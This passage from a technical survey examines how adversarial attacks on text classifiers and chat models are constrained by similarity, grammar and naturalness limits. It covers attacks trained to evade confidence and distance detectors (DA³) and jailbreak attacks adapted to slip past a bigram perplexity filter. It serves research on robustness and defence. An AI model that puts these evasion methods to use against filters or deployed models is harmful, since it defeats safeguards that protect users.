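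This is weak evidence for the value of strict limits. One training set received nine times as many adversarial examples as the other, so the difference in accuracy could come from their number as well as their quality. Using 825 examples from each attack would have separated the two effects. Adding adversarial examples did not improve robustness, which contradicts the paper that introduced TextFooler. Morris and colleagues found that their own results varied a lot between training runs, so they suggest that the TextFooler researchers may have trained only one model per dataset and happened to get a good one.

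### Whether the synonyms are synonyms

Chiang and Lee found that most lists of candidate substitutes include bad ones, which makes thresholds more important. They began with PWWS, an attack that applies no similarity threshold and takes its candidates from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms by sense. "Commend" is a synonym for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", while "urge" is a synonym in "the travel agent recommends not to travel". PWWS doesn't distinguish between these senses, so it could turn the first sentence into "I highly urge it".

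PWWS replaced 26,600 words in 4,140 successful attacks on a news classifier. Only 20.2% of the substitutes were synonyms for the original word as it was used in the text, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of that word. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense.

Lists from learned models were worse by this measure. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense. When Chiang and Lee hid the word and had BERT fill the gap, on average only 0.08 of its top 30 suggestions were synonyms in the right sense, and the lists sometimes included antonyms. BERT learned which words are likely in a given context, and "bad" is as likely as "good" after "the acting is". A model of the data distribution p(x) can therefore supply words that fit the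 context, but they won't necessarily keep the original meaning.

These counts are somewhat harsh. Chiang and Lee accepted only synonyms listed in WordNet and relied on a program to identify each word's sense, so some of the candidates they rejected may be acceptable in context. But many of the examples they print are plainly wrong, such as "Private Team" becoming "Privy Remit".

They then tested how well a threshold for word vectors could separate synonyms in the right sense from each kind of bad substitute, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.98 for antonyms and at least 0.90 for random words, but only 0.627 for synonyms in the wrong sense and 0.433 for other forms of the same word. These forms tend to be closer to the original word than true synonyms are, so raising the threshold favours them.

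The sentence encoder was an even weaker limit. The average USE similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above when up to ten words of a news item were replaced with random common words, and many attacks set their thresholds around 0.85 or lower. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. Chiang and Lee explain that most sentence encoders never learned to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

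Chiang and Lee's results also cast doubt on part of TFAdjusted's improvement. Because high thresholds favour other forms of the same word, TFAdjusted often made changes such as "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". Its grammar checker, LanguageTool, should have stopped these. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into a wrong form. LanguageTool detected an average of 0.97 errors per item. Morris and colleagues report that none of TFAdjusted's examples added grammatical errors, but they relied on LanguageTool to detect them.

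Hauser and colleagues compared thresholds with human judgement more directly by having people rate single replacements in context, from 1 to 7. BAE requires a USE similarity of 0.936 and TextFooler one of 0.878, yet BAE's replacements received an average rating of 1.85 and TextFooler's 3.47. BAE's stricter sentence threshold did not make up for its worse candidates, which come straight from BERT, whereas TextFooler draws on counter-fitted vectors and also has a word threshold.

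### When the similarity model is the one that is fooled

An attack with a meaning limit involves two models, the classifier and the model that measures similarity, and either can be wrong. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example from SNLI in which the classifier correctly answers that "Two bearded men sit side by side" implies "Two men are sitting down". The attack changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly answers that the two sentences now contradict each other. But USE gives the change a similarity of 0.93, so an attack with a threshold of 0.9 would count the second answer as an error by the classifier.

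Let F be the target model, S the similarity score between the original text x and the altered text x′, and ε the threshold. x′ counts as a successful attack if F(x′) ≠ F(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε. If such an x′ preserves the meaning of x, it is a first-order adversarial example, and the error is in F. If x′ meets the threshold but does not preserve the meaning, it is a second-order adversarial example, and the error is in S regardless of F's output.

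Morris attacked a similarity model directly to measure how easily such sentences pass it. His program replaces words with antonyms from WordNet and succeeds if it changes at least three words while the similarity stays above ε. In one result, "it may please those who love movies" became "it may displease those who hate movies" and "young" fans became "old" ones, with a USE similarity of 0.92. A second program attacks the classifier in the usual way, using synonyms and the same threshold. Both programs use the language model GPT-2 to reject words that are much less likely in context than the original.

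Morris ran both attacks at many values of ε and plotted the synonym attack's success rate against the antonym attack's, which he calls a constraint robustness curve. A good similarity model lets many synonym attacks through before it lets any antonym attacks through, so its curve rises steeply. He scores the curve by dividing the area under it by the largest area possible given the two attacks' highest success rates. If those rates were 70% and 30%, for example, the largest area would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and a curve with an area of 0.105 would score 0.5.

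| BERT classifier for | Score with BERTScore as the limit | Score with USE as the limit |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.590 | 0.730 |
| SST-2 | 0.290 | 0.423 |
| MR | 0.382 | 0.383 |

USE did better than BERTScore in all nine combinations of classifier and dataset, though the difference was negligible on MR with BERT. Morris calls BERTScore "nearly ineffectual" as a limit, but adds that neither model scored especially high. At any threshold, first-order examples were more than twice as common as second-order ones. He takes this as a sign that most reported attacks expose errors in the classifier.

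That conclusion depends on how he counted, and his method makes second-order examples look rarer than they are. He assumed that WordNet synonyms preserve meaning, but Chiang and Lee later found that most WordNet substitutes in successful PWWS attacks have the wrong sense, so some of his first-order examples are probably second-order ones. The antonym attack also needs three words with suitable antonyms, which many short sentences lack.

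Morris also compared the two models on ordinary tests of paraphrase recognition, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On pairs of questions from the website Quora, USE scored 0.827 and BERTScore 0.764. On PAWS, whose pairs share most of their words but may differ in meaning, USE fell to 0.608 and BERTScore to 0.662. The PAWS pairs look much more like the output of an attack than the Quora pairs do. A similarity model that is fairly reliable on text people normally write can therefore do little better than chance on text an attacker submits.

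### Thresholds without reasons

Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*, complain that researchers usually don't choose similarity thresholds deliberately, and that earlier work cannot explain why a threshold is, for instance, 0.85. Published papers also differ on what the thresholds are. Chiang and Lee give TextFooler's sentence threshold as 0.878 and BAE's as 0.936, while Zhan and colleagues give 0.5 and 0.8. Differences of scale can add to the confusion. According to Hauser and colleagues, TextFooler's official value is 0.841, but this is an angular similarity, which falls in proportion to the angle between the two sentence vectors, and it corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.878.

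Zhan and colleagues varied one constraint at a time in attacks on BERT. Raising the similarity threshold for either words or sentences lowered the success rate, and USE lowered it more than BERTScore did. The word threshold also led to more grammatical errors, which fits Chiang and Lee's finding that it favours wrong forms of the same word.

They then designed two standard sets of rules and ran eight existing attacks under each, without changing the attacks' search methods. The strict set requires a BERTScore of at least 0.95 and allows up to 20 replacement candidates per word from a hand-built dictionary. The loose set uses 20 suggestions from a language model and has no similarity threshold. Averaged over the eight attacks and two datasets, the success rate was 52% under the attacks' own rules, 28% under the strict set and 82% under the loose set. TextFooler's success rate on news items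 ranged from 8.3% to 85.2%, depending on the rules.

The strict sentences were closer to their originals, with an average USE similarity of 0.90 instead of 0.86, and the attacks changed 7.5% of the words instead of 16.3%. The study shows that the rules largely determine the success rate, and it gives other researchers a common set of rules. It cannot show that requiring a BERTScore of 0.95 preserves meaning, because no human readers took part and it checks one learned score mostly against other automatic ones.

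In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), researchers rewrote statements to fool either human judges or a program that detects lies. Of the statements aimed at people, 97.7% had a cosine similarity above 0.80 to the original, but only 65.8% reached 0.90. Both thresholds are common, and the choice between them determines whether almost none or about a third of these rewritten statements count as invalid.

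Other recent work still treats a high score as evidence that the meaning survived. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) reports attacks on language models that review scientific papers. The researchers used BERTScore to compare only the sentences that differed between the original and altered papers, which was sensible because unchanged sentences would have raised the score. But they conclude from these scores that most changes are faithful to the meaning, and Morris found BERTScore easy to fool with antonyms.

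### Why a perfect test would already be a classifier

A similarity model good enough to solve these problems completely would arguably make the attack pointless. Suppose a test T(x, x′) returned yes exactly when x and x′ have the same correct label. Anyone could then classify a new sentence by using T to compare it with one labelled sentence from each class and returning the label of the one that matches. This method would never be wrong, so a researcher who had T for finding a classifier's errors would already have a classifier that no adversarial sentence could fool.

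In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) prove that constructing a distance aligned with the correct labels is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. A distance is aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different one. With such a distance, one could classify every new input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled example.

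If the distance is not aligned, some inputs have no good threshold. Suppose an original's nearest neighbour with a different label is at distance d, and another input with the same label as the original is farther away than d. A threshold below d excludes the farther input, so a classifier that is robust within the threshold may still misclassify it. A threshold above d includes the neighbour with the different label, so a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere within the threshold must misclassify that neighbour.

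Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the second problem on MNIST. One classifier was proven to be right on 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, assuming that such changes never alter which digit the image shows. The researchers changed images within this limit to try to turn one digit into another. The classifier agreed with human readers on only 60% of the images changed by a program and 12% of those changed by hand.

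The argument rules out a perfect test, but an attack doesn't need one. The attacker has the original text and its correct label, and only has to judge whether a particular change alters that label. Judging whether changing "film" to "films" alters a review's label is much easier than labelling the review. A test that works only for small changes to labelled sentences doesn't provide a general classifier, because most new sentences aren't that close to a labelled one.

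An imperfect test can also remove many invalid sentences. Suppose 30% of the sentences that fool a classifier are valid, and a test accepts 80% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones. Out of every 100 sentences, it accepts 24 valid and 14 invalid ones, raising the valid share from 30% to 63%. Hauser and colleagues estimated that at least 96% of the attacks they studied were invalid, but they also found that replacements with higher word or sentence similarity were much more likely to satisfy readers. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people judged the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym replacement. Their judgment stayed the same after the replacement for 85% of the original sentences and for 71% of the altered versions on which the replacement fooled the classifier.

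The lower figure may be partly due to the way an attack selects its sentences. An attack tries candidates until one succeeds, which can turn a small error rate into a large one. If a test wrongly accepts 5% of invalid candidates and an attack tries 50 of them, the chance that the test accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, assuming that the errors are independent. An error rate measured on ordinary pairs of sentences is therefore a poor guide to the validity of the sentences an attack returns. To measure that, researchers have to ask people to label a sample of those sentences.

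Some recent attacks replace the embedding with a large language model. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), one model writes the adversarial sentence and another scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. Raising the minimum score keeps the sentence closer to the original, but fewer attempts succeed because the attack has a limited number of rounds to reach that score.

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* separately checks that the core assertion is unchanged, which may catch errors that a similarity score misses. For example, "Two women are standing down" could pass the similarity threshold but should fail this check. In the example with 50 candidates, adding a second test that errs independently 5% of the time would cut the chance of a wrong acceptance from 92% to about 12%. But two models that learned from similar text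 may well make the same mistakes, and the second test would then catch far fewer of them.

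## Limits on how unnatural a sentence may be

Edit limits and meaning limits both compare the altered sentence x′ with an original. A naturalness limit does not need the original, because it depends only on how typical x′ is of natural text. It therefore makes the data distribution p(x) an explicit constraint on the attacker. Researchers have scored naturalness with a language model, the target model itself, a detector trained on earlier attacks, or a table of word counts. These scores often differ on which sentences are natural.

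### Limits based on a language model

The simplest limit is a cap on perplexity. A sentence x′ of n words passes if p(x′)^(−1/n) ≤ c, or equivalently, if its average log probability per word is at least −log c. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) lists perplexity among the usual measures of an adversarial text's quality. The probabilities usually come from a small version of GPT-2.

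A fixed cap applies the same standard to every text, so an unusual original can break it before the attacker has changed a word. The limit used by Kuleshov and colleagues, |log P(x′) − log P(x)| < γ, compares the altered text x′ with the original x. This allows an unusual original to have an equally unusual altered version, but checking it requires the original. They set γ to 2 nats, so the altered text's probability had to stay within a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 of the original's. The limit applies to the text as a whole, so a replacement that makes the text more likely can offset one that makes it less likely.

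P was a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The researchers applied the limit to restaurant reviews and news articles. They dropped it for spam because the original messages were often malformed, and the researchers saw no need for the altered ones to be better.

People rated the altered texts about as well written as the originals. On a scale from 1 to 5, the altered restaurant reviews averaged 2.38 for writing quality and the originals 2.37. The altered news articles averaged 2.47 and the originals 2.72. But when people compared 500 altered reviews and 500 altered articles with their originals, they rated only 57% of the reviews and 51% of the articles as 4 or 5 for similarity, where 5 meant identical. About a fifth of each got a 1 or a 2. The altered texts had passed a limit on changes in meaning as well as the limit on unnaturalness.

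Some of the errors show why the language model didn't help. "Monday, March 16" became "Thursday, March 16", and "republican Trump" became "republican Obama". Weekday names appear in the same contexts, so a trigram model gives them similar probabilities. The classifier had to tell real news from fake, and a wrong date or name could make a true report false.

Kuleshov and colleagues also tried using each limit alone and using neither. With neither, "i used to come here" became "i traditions gs come here". Each limit alone greatly improved the text but left its own kind of error. The researchers judged this by reading examples and didn't count the errors, so the comparison can't show how often the correct label changes under a naturalness limit alone.

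### A natural sentence with the opposite label

An example with invented probabilities shows what such a limit misses. An attacker starts from the positive review "the film is a delight" and may use any sentence with a perplexity of at most 100. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive and that a language model gives the words "the film is a" a probability of 0.000005. For the next word, it gives "delight" a probability of 0.4%, "mess" 0.5% and "corker", an old-fashioned word for something excellent, 0.0001%.

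| Sentence (all probabilities invented) | p(x) | Perplexity | Probability among positive reviews | Probability among negative reviews | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the film is a delight | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 35 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁸ | positive |
| the film is a mess | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 33 | 0.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ | negative |
| the film is a corker | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 182 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.1 × 10⁻¹² | positive |

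The cap accepts "mess" and rejects "corker", although only "corker" keeps the label. A limit of 2 nats on the change in log probability does the same, since "mess" differs from the original by 0.2 nats and "corker" by 8.3. Lowering the cap can't fix this, because "mess" is slightly more natural than "delight", and any cap that accepts the original therefore also accepts "mess".

Averaging the two class columns gives p(x), which doesn't show how much the two sentences differ within a class. Among positive reviews, "mess" is 39 times less likely than "delight". But anyone who knew both class columns could already classify the reviews using Bayes' rule. The probability that "the film is a delight" is positive is 0.5 × 3.9 / 2.0, or 97.5%, and the probability that "the film is a mess" is positive is 2%.

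A limit on p(x) alone therefore doesn't determine the correct label. It also doesn't require the sentence to be related to the original, so "the soup was cold" would pass if the language model had also been trained on restaurant reviews.

### Scores from the target model

A defender who wants to filter out adversarial text already has the target model, and can use it to look for inputs that are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data it learned from. The cheapest score is the maximum softmax probability. Softmax is the function that turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities P(y|x) that add up to 1, and the score is the largest of them:

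MSP(x) = max P(y|x), taken over all labels y.

The maximum softmax probability, MSP(x′), is the highest probability the classifier gives to any label for the altered sentence x′. With two labels, it lies between 0.5 and 1. A limit on MSP requires MSP(x′) to be at least some threshold t, so it rejects sentences whose label the classifier is unsure of.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a sentence lies from the training data inside the network. If h is the sentence's embedding, μ the average embedding of the training data and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together, then

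MD(x) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

Dividing by the covariance makes the distance depend on how much the embeddings usually vary. Suppose an embedding has just two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A shift of 10 from the mean in the first number gives a distance of 10, while the same shift in the second gives a distance of 1. The limit caps this distance for the altered sentence, MD(x′).

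Neither score is likely to rule out "the film is a mess", because a good classifier labels it negative with high confidence and the training data contain many similar reviews.

In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, Chiang and Lee (2022) asked whether adversarial sentences are out-of-distribution. Using classifiers for long film reviews (IMDB), short film reviews (SST-2) and news topics (AG-News), they compared ordinary test texts with texts from other datasets and with the output of four word-replacement attacks: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TFAdjusted.

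Word counts didn't separate the groups reliably. The attacks had replaced less than a quarter of the words, so the altered texts used much the same vocabulary as the originals. The researchers then fitted Gaussian distributions to the network's activations at each of its 12 layers, one per class, with a shared covariance. They scored each text by its likelihood under the best-fitting class. Because the covariance is shared, this score ranks texts by their Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average.

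Texts from other datasets stood out as early as the first layer. Adversarial texts looked like ordinary ones until about the tenth layer and were usually easiest to detect in the last. Because the score uses the best-fitting class, it can't detect a change of label. A positive review rewritten as a typical negative one would fit the negative class.

The classifier's confidence worked better for adversarial text. Chiang and Lee report the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen adversarial one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

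| Attack | IMDB | SST-2 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| PWWS | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| BAE | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| TFAdjusted | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The TFAdjusted figures for SST-2 and AG-News rest on few examples, because that attack rarely succeeds. The classifier was sometimes quite confident about texts from other datasets, so confidence did not reliably identify them. For these texts, the second layer gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00. Chiang and Lee therefore propose a filter that first uses the second layer to remove texts from other datasets and then uses confidence to remove adversarial ones.

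These results suggest that much of what the detectors find comes from how attacks stop. An attack that stops at the first wrong answer leaves the sentence just across the border between two labels, where the target model's confidence is low. The sentence itself may be quite ordinary. An attacker can avoid the low confidence by searching for longer, as Kuleshov and colleagues had already done. Their search aimed for a score of 0.9 for the wrong label, and in many of their printed examples the target model was more than 90% sure of that label.

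### DA³ and the cost of looking ordinary

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DA3*, built both scores into the training of an attack, after first measuring how far earlier attacks depart from ordinary text. BERT's confidence was clearly lower on sentences that BERT-Attack had altered to fool it than on the originals. Most originals had an MSP above 0.9. On MRPC, where the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same, most altered examples were below 0.6, close to the minimum of 0.5. The shift in confidence appeared on all four datasets. The shift in Mahalanobis distance was clear on SST-2, weaker on MRPC and not evident on the other two.

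DA³ starts from BERT and trains a small set of added weights, leaving the rest of the network as it was. The training changes which words BERT prefers when it fills a gap in a sentence. The training objective, or loss, is a sum of two terms that the training tries to make small:

L = L_MSP + L_MD

L_MSP = Σ exp(P(original label)) / [exp(P(original label)) + exp(P(wrong label))]

L_MD = Σ log MD

The sums run over the altered examples. When there are two possible labels, the confidence term for one example falls from 0.73, when the classifier is certain of the original label, to 0.27, when it is certain of the wrong one. The distance term falls as the altered embedding gets closer to the training data. The logarithm keeps the two terms on a similar scale.

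The terms can conflict, and during training they often moved in opposite directions from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that satisfied the distance term perfectly might just reproduce the original sentence, which would not work as an attack.

After training, the attack replaces words with the trained model's suggestions, in the usual order of importance, and stops if it has changed 40% of the tokens without succeeding. So it still has an edit limit and starts from an original text. On SST-2 it changed 10.7% of the words on average.

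Wang and colleagues count an attack as fully successful only if the target model gives the wrong answer and a detector doesn't flag the sentence. They removed each term of the loss in turn. The table shows the confidence term's effect on attacks on BERT. The middle column shows how often the confidence detector flagged sentences that fooled BERT.

| Dataset and loss | Attack success | Successes flagged | Successful and not flagged |
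|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, both terms | 77.17% | 29.74% | 54.22% |
| SST-2, without the confidence term | 98.26% | 51.89% | 47.27% |
| RTE, both terms | 98.51% | 26.77% | 72.14% |
| RTE, without the confidence term | 98.51% | 28.28% | 70.65% |
| MRPC, both terms | 99.16% | 24.51% | 74.86% |
| MRPC, without the confidence term | 99.16% | 26.20% | 73.18% |

On SST-2, an attack that ignored confidence did far better when measured by success rate alone, but worse when detection was also counted. This is good evidence that judging attacks by success rate alone can favour the wrong one. The effect is much smaller on RTE, where the classifier decides whether one text implies another, and on MRPC.

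Removing the confidence term on SST-2 raised attack success by 21 percentage points. This is also puzzling, because the term rewards the wrong label and removing it should make the attack fail more often. The paper calls the result interesting but doesn't explain it. The distance term lowered the share that the distance detector flagged on SST-2 only from 2.84% to 2.73%, and it lowered attack success by six points.

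With a plainer loss, which only trains the model to push the classifier towards the wrong label, 63.03% of the SST-2 attacks succeeded without being flagged by the confidence detector, compared with 54.22% for DA³. DA³ did better on RTE and MRPC. A detector that looks for low confidence treats a sentence as natural if the classifier confidently mislabels it, so it isn't surprising that an ordinary attack objective is sometimes enough to evade it.

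These scores also don't measure how natural a sentence seems to a reader. DeepWordBug attacks by misspelling words, which a person would notice at once. In one film review, it changed "blend" to "blsend". Yet it beat DA³ on SST-2 under both detectors. With the confidence-based detector, 57.57% of DeepWordBug's attacks succeeded without being flagged, compared with 54.22% of DA³'s. With the distance-based detector, the figures were 80.77% and 75.06%.

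The scores also depend on which model computes them. The confidence detector flagged 30% of DA³'s successes on SST-2 when BERT was the target. When Wang and colleagues tested the same altered sentences on Llama 2, a larger language model from Meta, 29.42% of them succeeded, and the detector flagged only about 2.5% of those successes.

### What human readers made of the output

Wang and colleagues asked three judges to read 50 pairs of original and altered examples from SST-2 and 50 from MRPC. The judges scored grammar from 1 to 5, chose a label, and marked each altered example as similar to its original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0).

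| Judgement | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, original → altered | 4.37 → 4.12 | 4.86 → 4.62 |
| Judges' label matches the dataset's, original → altered | 74% → 68% | 76% → 68% |
| Similarity, TextFooler → DA³ | 0.66 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.88 |

The altered sentences are only slightly less grammatical than the originals. After the attack, the judges agreed with the dataset's labels on three fewer examples out of 50 on SST-2 and four fewer on MRPC. These drops are too small to tell whether the attack changed the labels or the judges were inconsistent. The judges had also disagreed with the dataset on about a quarter of the originals, so their disagreement on an altered example doesn't prove that its label changed. The attack assumes that the dataset's label still applies to each altered example, but the judges chose a different label for 32% of them.

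Morris and colleagues criticised the same similarity question in the original test of TextFooler, because people can mistake shared words for shared meaning. Nobody checked the altered examples from the other two datasets, which matters a great deal for one of them.

### When the target model is right about the altered sentence

CoLA is a collection of sentences from books and articles on linguistics, each labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. The DA³ attack succeeded on 96.58% of the CoLA sentences that BERT had classified correctly. In one of the printed successes, "The car was driven by John to Maine" became "The car was amounted by John to Maine". In another, "The sailors rode the breeze clear of the rocks" became "The sailors wandered the breeze clear of the rocks". BERT marked both altered sentences as unacceptable, and most English speakers would agree. The attack had changed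 the correct label, so BERT's new answers were right.

Replacing a word in a film review with a synonym rarely changes whether the review is favourable. In a grammar test such as the widely used CoLA dataset, a synonym that doesn't fit the sentence is enough to change the correct answer. The same problem affects Morris and colleagues' imaginary classifier, which distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English.

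The naturalness scores let nearly all of these sentences through. The confidence detector flagged 2.93% of the successes on CoLA, and the distance detector flagged 3.42%. A simple explanation is that CoLA's training data contain many unacceptable sentences, so an ungrammatical sentence is typical of that data. A classifier that correctly detects the error can also be confident about it. "The film is a mess" passes a perplexity cap for the same reason. Both classes belong to the distribution, so changing a sentence from one class to the other doesn't take it outside the distribution.

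The number of invalid CoLA successes is unknown because the paper prints only three of the successes and no judges rated the rest. But the 96.58% success rate can't be read as BERT's error rate on altered sentences.

### A detector trained on attacks

Wang, Bao and colleagues tried to capture unnaturalness more directly. They trained a version of BERT to distinguish original texts from the output of four attacks, which misspelled words, replaced them or rephrased the whole sentence. The detector's estimate of the probability that a text is adversarial became a score, the degree of anomaly. They then required

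F(x′) ≠ F(x), d(x′, x) < σ and Degree(x′) < 0.5,

where d is the attack's usual distance from the original and σ its usual threshold. The new limit thus adds to the distance limit and doesn't replace it.

On SST-2, a detector trained for one attack caught 98.8% of DeepWordBug's misspelled texts, which a confidence score often misses. On a set of MR film reviews, half original and half altered, the detector for TextFooler classified 86.3% correctly. A general detector, trained on the output of all four attacks, also worked on three attacks outside its training data. Two of these resembled attacks it was trained on, since one misspells words and the other replaces them with synonyms.

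The attacks' success rates fell sharply under the new limit. Wang, Bao and colleagues conclude that language models are more robust than earlier papers claimed. The result fits what Morris and colleagues found with strict meaning limits, and it has the same weakness. The detector was trained on data in which every attack's output was labelled an anomaly, including sentences that readers would find faultless. It may therefore have learned to recognise patterns typical of these attacks, and a limit that rejects whatever looks like TextFooler's output will lower TextFooler's success rate even if the rejected sentences were valid.

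Unlike a language model, which learns only from natural text, the detector also learned from attacks, so it resembles the discriminators that some generators train against.

### Counting word pairs in attacks on chat models

Limits are less common in research on chat models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. The prompt has no correct label that an edit could change. Its success depends on the model's response, which a second model, the judge, checks against the harmful request. A naturalness limit can therefore be used alone here, whereas a film review also needs a limit that keeps edits from changing its correct label.

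The judge replaces the copied label, and it is also imperfect. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,000 responses by hand, and their judge agreed with 92% of those labels. They remark that a judge that detected every jailbreak would itself solve the problem of jailbreaks, much as a perfect test of whether a label is unchanged would itself be a classifier.

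Their paper proposes a threat model, a statement of what attackers may do and what defenders have to withstand. An attacker may send any prompt that is likely enough to occur in natural text. The measure is a table of counts. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and the researchers used pairs, called bigrams. They counted the pairs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles, online discussions and computer code. If C stands for a count, the probability of a token w₂ after w₁ is

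P(w₂|w₁) = C(w₁, w₂) / C(w₁).

For example, if "film" occurs a million times and "film is" occurs 20,000 times, "is" has a 2% probability of following "film". Adding 1 to the count of every pair keeps pairs that never occurred from having a probability of zero, which would make the perplexity infinite.

The program slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven adjacent pairs, and its perplexity is the geometric mean of their seven values of 1/P. A prompt passes only if every window's perplexity is below 38,276.

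Measuring perplexity over a window prevents a short strange passage from going unnoticed in a long ordinary prompt. If eight tokens in a 100-token prompt have a perplexity of 100,000 and the other 92 have a perplexity of 100, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 174.

Boreiko and colleagues chose the threshold so that 99.9% of windows from real text pass, and about 99.9% of the prompts in a separate collection of ordinary instructions also passed. The threshold is very loose. The Llama 2 tokenizer they used has 32,000 tokens, so a model that assigned every token equal probability at every step would give any text a perplexity of 32,000.

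Counting longer sequences made the filter worse. Most sequences of five or six tokens are rare even in natural text, so a threshold that lets natural text through also lets more strange text through. Pairs with a window of eight separated natural text from strange text best, but the score ignores everything beyond a token's immediate neighbour. For example, "Of the film is a lot of the" is nonsense, yet it consists entirely of common pairs.

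### Why counts instead of a neural network

Earlier filters used the perplexity of the prompt under a neural language model, often the target model itself. Boreiko and colleagues object that these scores aren't comparable between target models, because each model would set a different limit. It is hard to tell why a neural network assigns a text low probability, whereas a table of counts shows which pair was rare and in what kind of text it usually occurs. Looking up counts in the table takes little compute. Adversarial text can also fool a neural network, as Morris showed for similarity models.

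The researchers tested the bigram filter and a filter based on Llama 2's own perplexity on 50 harmful requests to Llama 2. The strongest attack succeeded on 90% of the requests without a filter and on 62% with either filter, once they had adapted it to each. The attack needed about 4.5 times as much compute against the Llama 2 filter. They argue that this filter would therefore look safer in a test with a fixed compute budget, although it stopped no more attacks in the end.

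On ordinary prompts, bigram and neural perplexity usually rise and fall together. For most text the bigram score is higher, so a low bigram score implies a low neural one. This did not hold for attacks optimised against the bigram score alone. A score calibrated on natural text can stop measuring naturalness when somebody searches for text that satisfies it.

### How real text and attacks compare

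Before being adapted to pass the filter, the most effective attacks used text with a much higher bigram perplexity than real text, and the filter reduced the success of the two strongest to almost zero. The strongest attack against Llama 2 relied heavily on bigrams that never occur in the trillion tokens. Boreiko and colleagues then compared five attacks on ten open models from 2023 and 2024, both without the filter and after adapting each attack to pass it.

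| Attack | Average success without the filter | Average success within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The adapted attacks used more frequent pairs, and their pairs were distributed more like those in ordinary instructions. PRS and GCG, which do not account for fluency in their original form, still outperformed the three attacks designed to produce fluent text. Blocking nearly every known attack string may therefore be little evidence of how well a filter protects the model against an attacker who knows about it. The same caution applies to the confidence and distance detectors, because the earlier attacks they were tested on were not designed to evade them.

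A stricter cap stops more attacks. When the cap let through 95% of real text instead of 99.9%, the strongest attack had trouble succeeding on more than a quarter of 50 requests to Llama 2. But a provider using that cap would also reject 5% of ordinary text instead of 0.1%, so the added security would make the model less useful.

The filter would burden speakers of some languages more than others. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 requests into 12 languages, and the filter, at its loose setting, rejected 68.7% of them in Finnish, 60.3% in Hungarian, 37.7% in French and 29.0% in German, compared with 0.3% in English and none in Chinese or Korean. They attribute the differences mainly to some languages having many word forms, though Russian also has many and the filter rejected only 1.0% of the Russian requests. The text collection is officially English only, and it contains other languages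 because its makers didn't filter them all out. A correctly written Finnish question is natural to a Finn, but its word pairs are rare in that collection, so the filter often rejects it as it would an attack.

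## Generators that search near the original in a learned space

A generator trained on natural text should write few sentences that a naturalness limit would reject. The attacker also needs sentences close to the original, which Zhao and colleagues find by searching the generator's internal space.

### Sentences as points in a space

Their generator G turns a vector z, a list of 100 numbers, into a sentence G(z). The latent space is the space of all such vectors. A random z produces a random sentence that resembles the training data. An inverter I takes a sentence x and estimates the vector that G would turn into x. An attacker can start at this estimate, I(x), move a short way in any direction, and use G to turn the new vector into a sentence.

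One step in the learned space can change several words, the word order and the length of a sentence at once. When searching near "Some dogs are running on a deserted beach", the generator produced "Some dogs are running on a grassy field" and "A dog is running down a trail".

### Training the generator and the inverter

The generator is part of a Wasserstein GAN, a pair of networks that train against each other. The other network, the critic C, learns to give natural data higher scores than generated data, while the generator learns to close the gap:

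min over G, max over C: E[C(x)] − E[C(G(z))]

The first average runs over natural data x and the second over random vectors z. Training rewards the generator for output that resembles the training data as a whole, but it doesn't specify which sentence each vector should produce.

GAN training works by making many tiny adjustments to the output, which is impossible with words. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a model called ARAE, in which an encoder turns each sentence into a code of 300 numbers, the GAN learns to produce such codes, and a decoder turns codes back into sentences. They trained it on SNLI sentences of up to ten words.

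The inverter comes last. Its training objective has two parts:

min over I: E‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + λ E[L(z, I(G(z)))]

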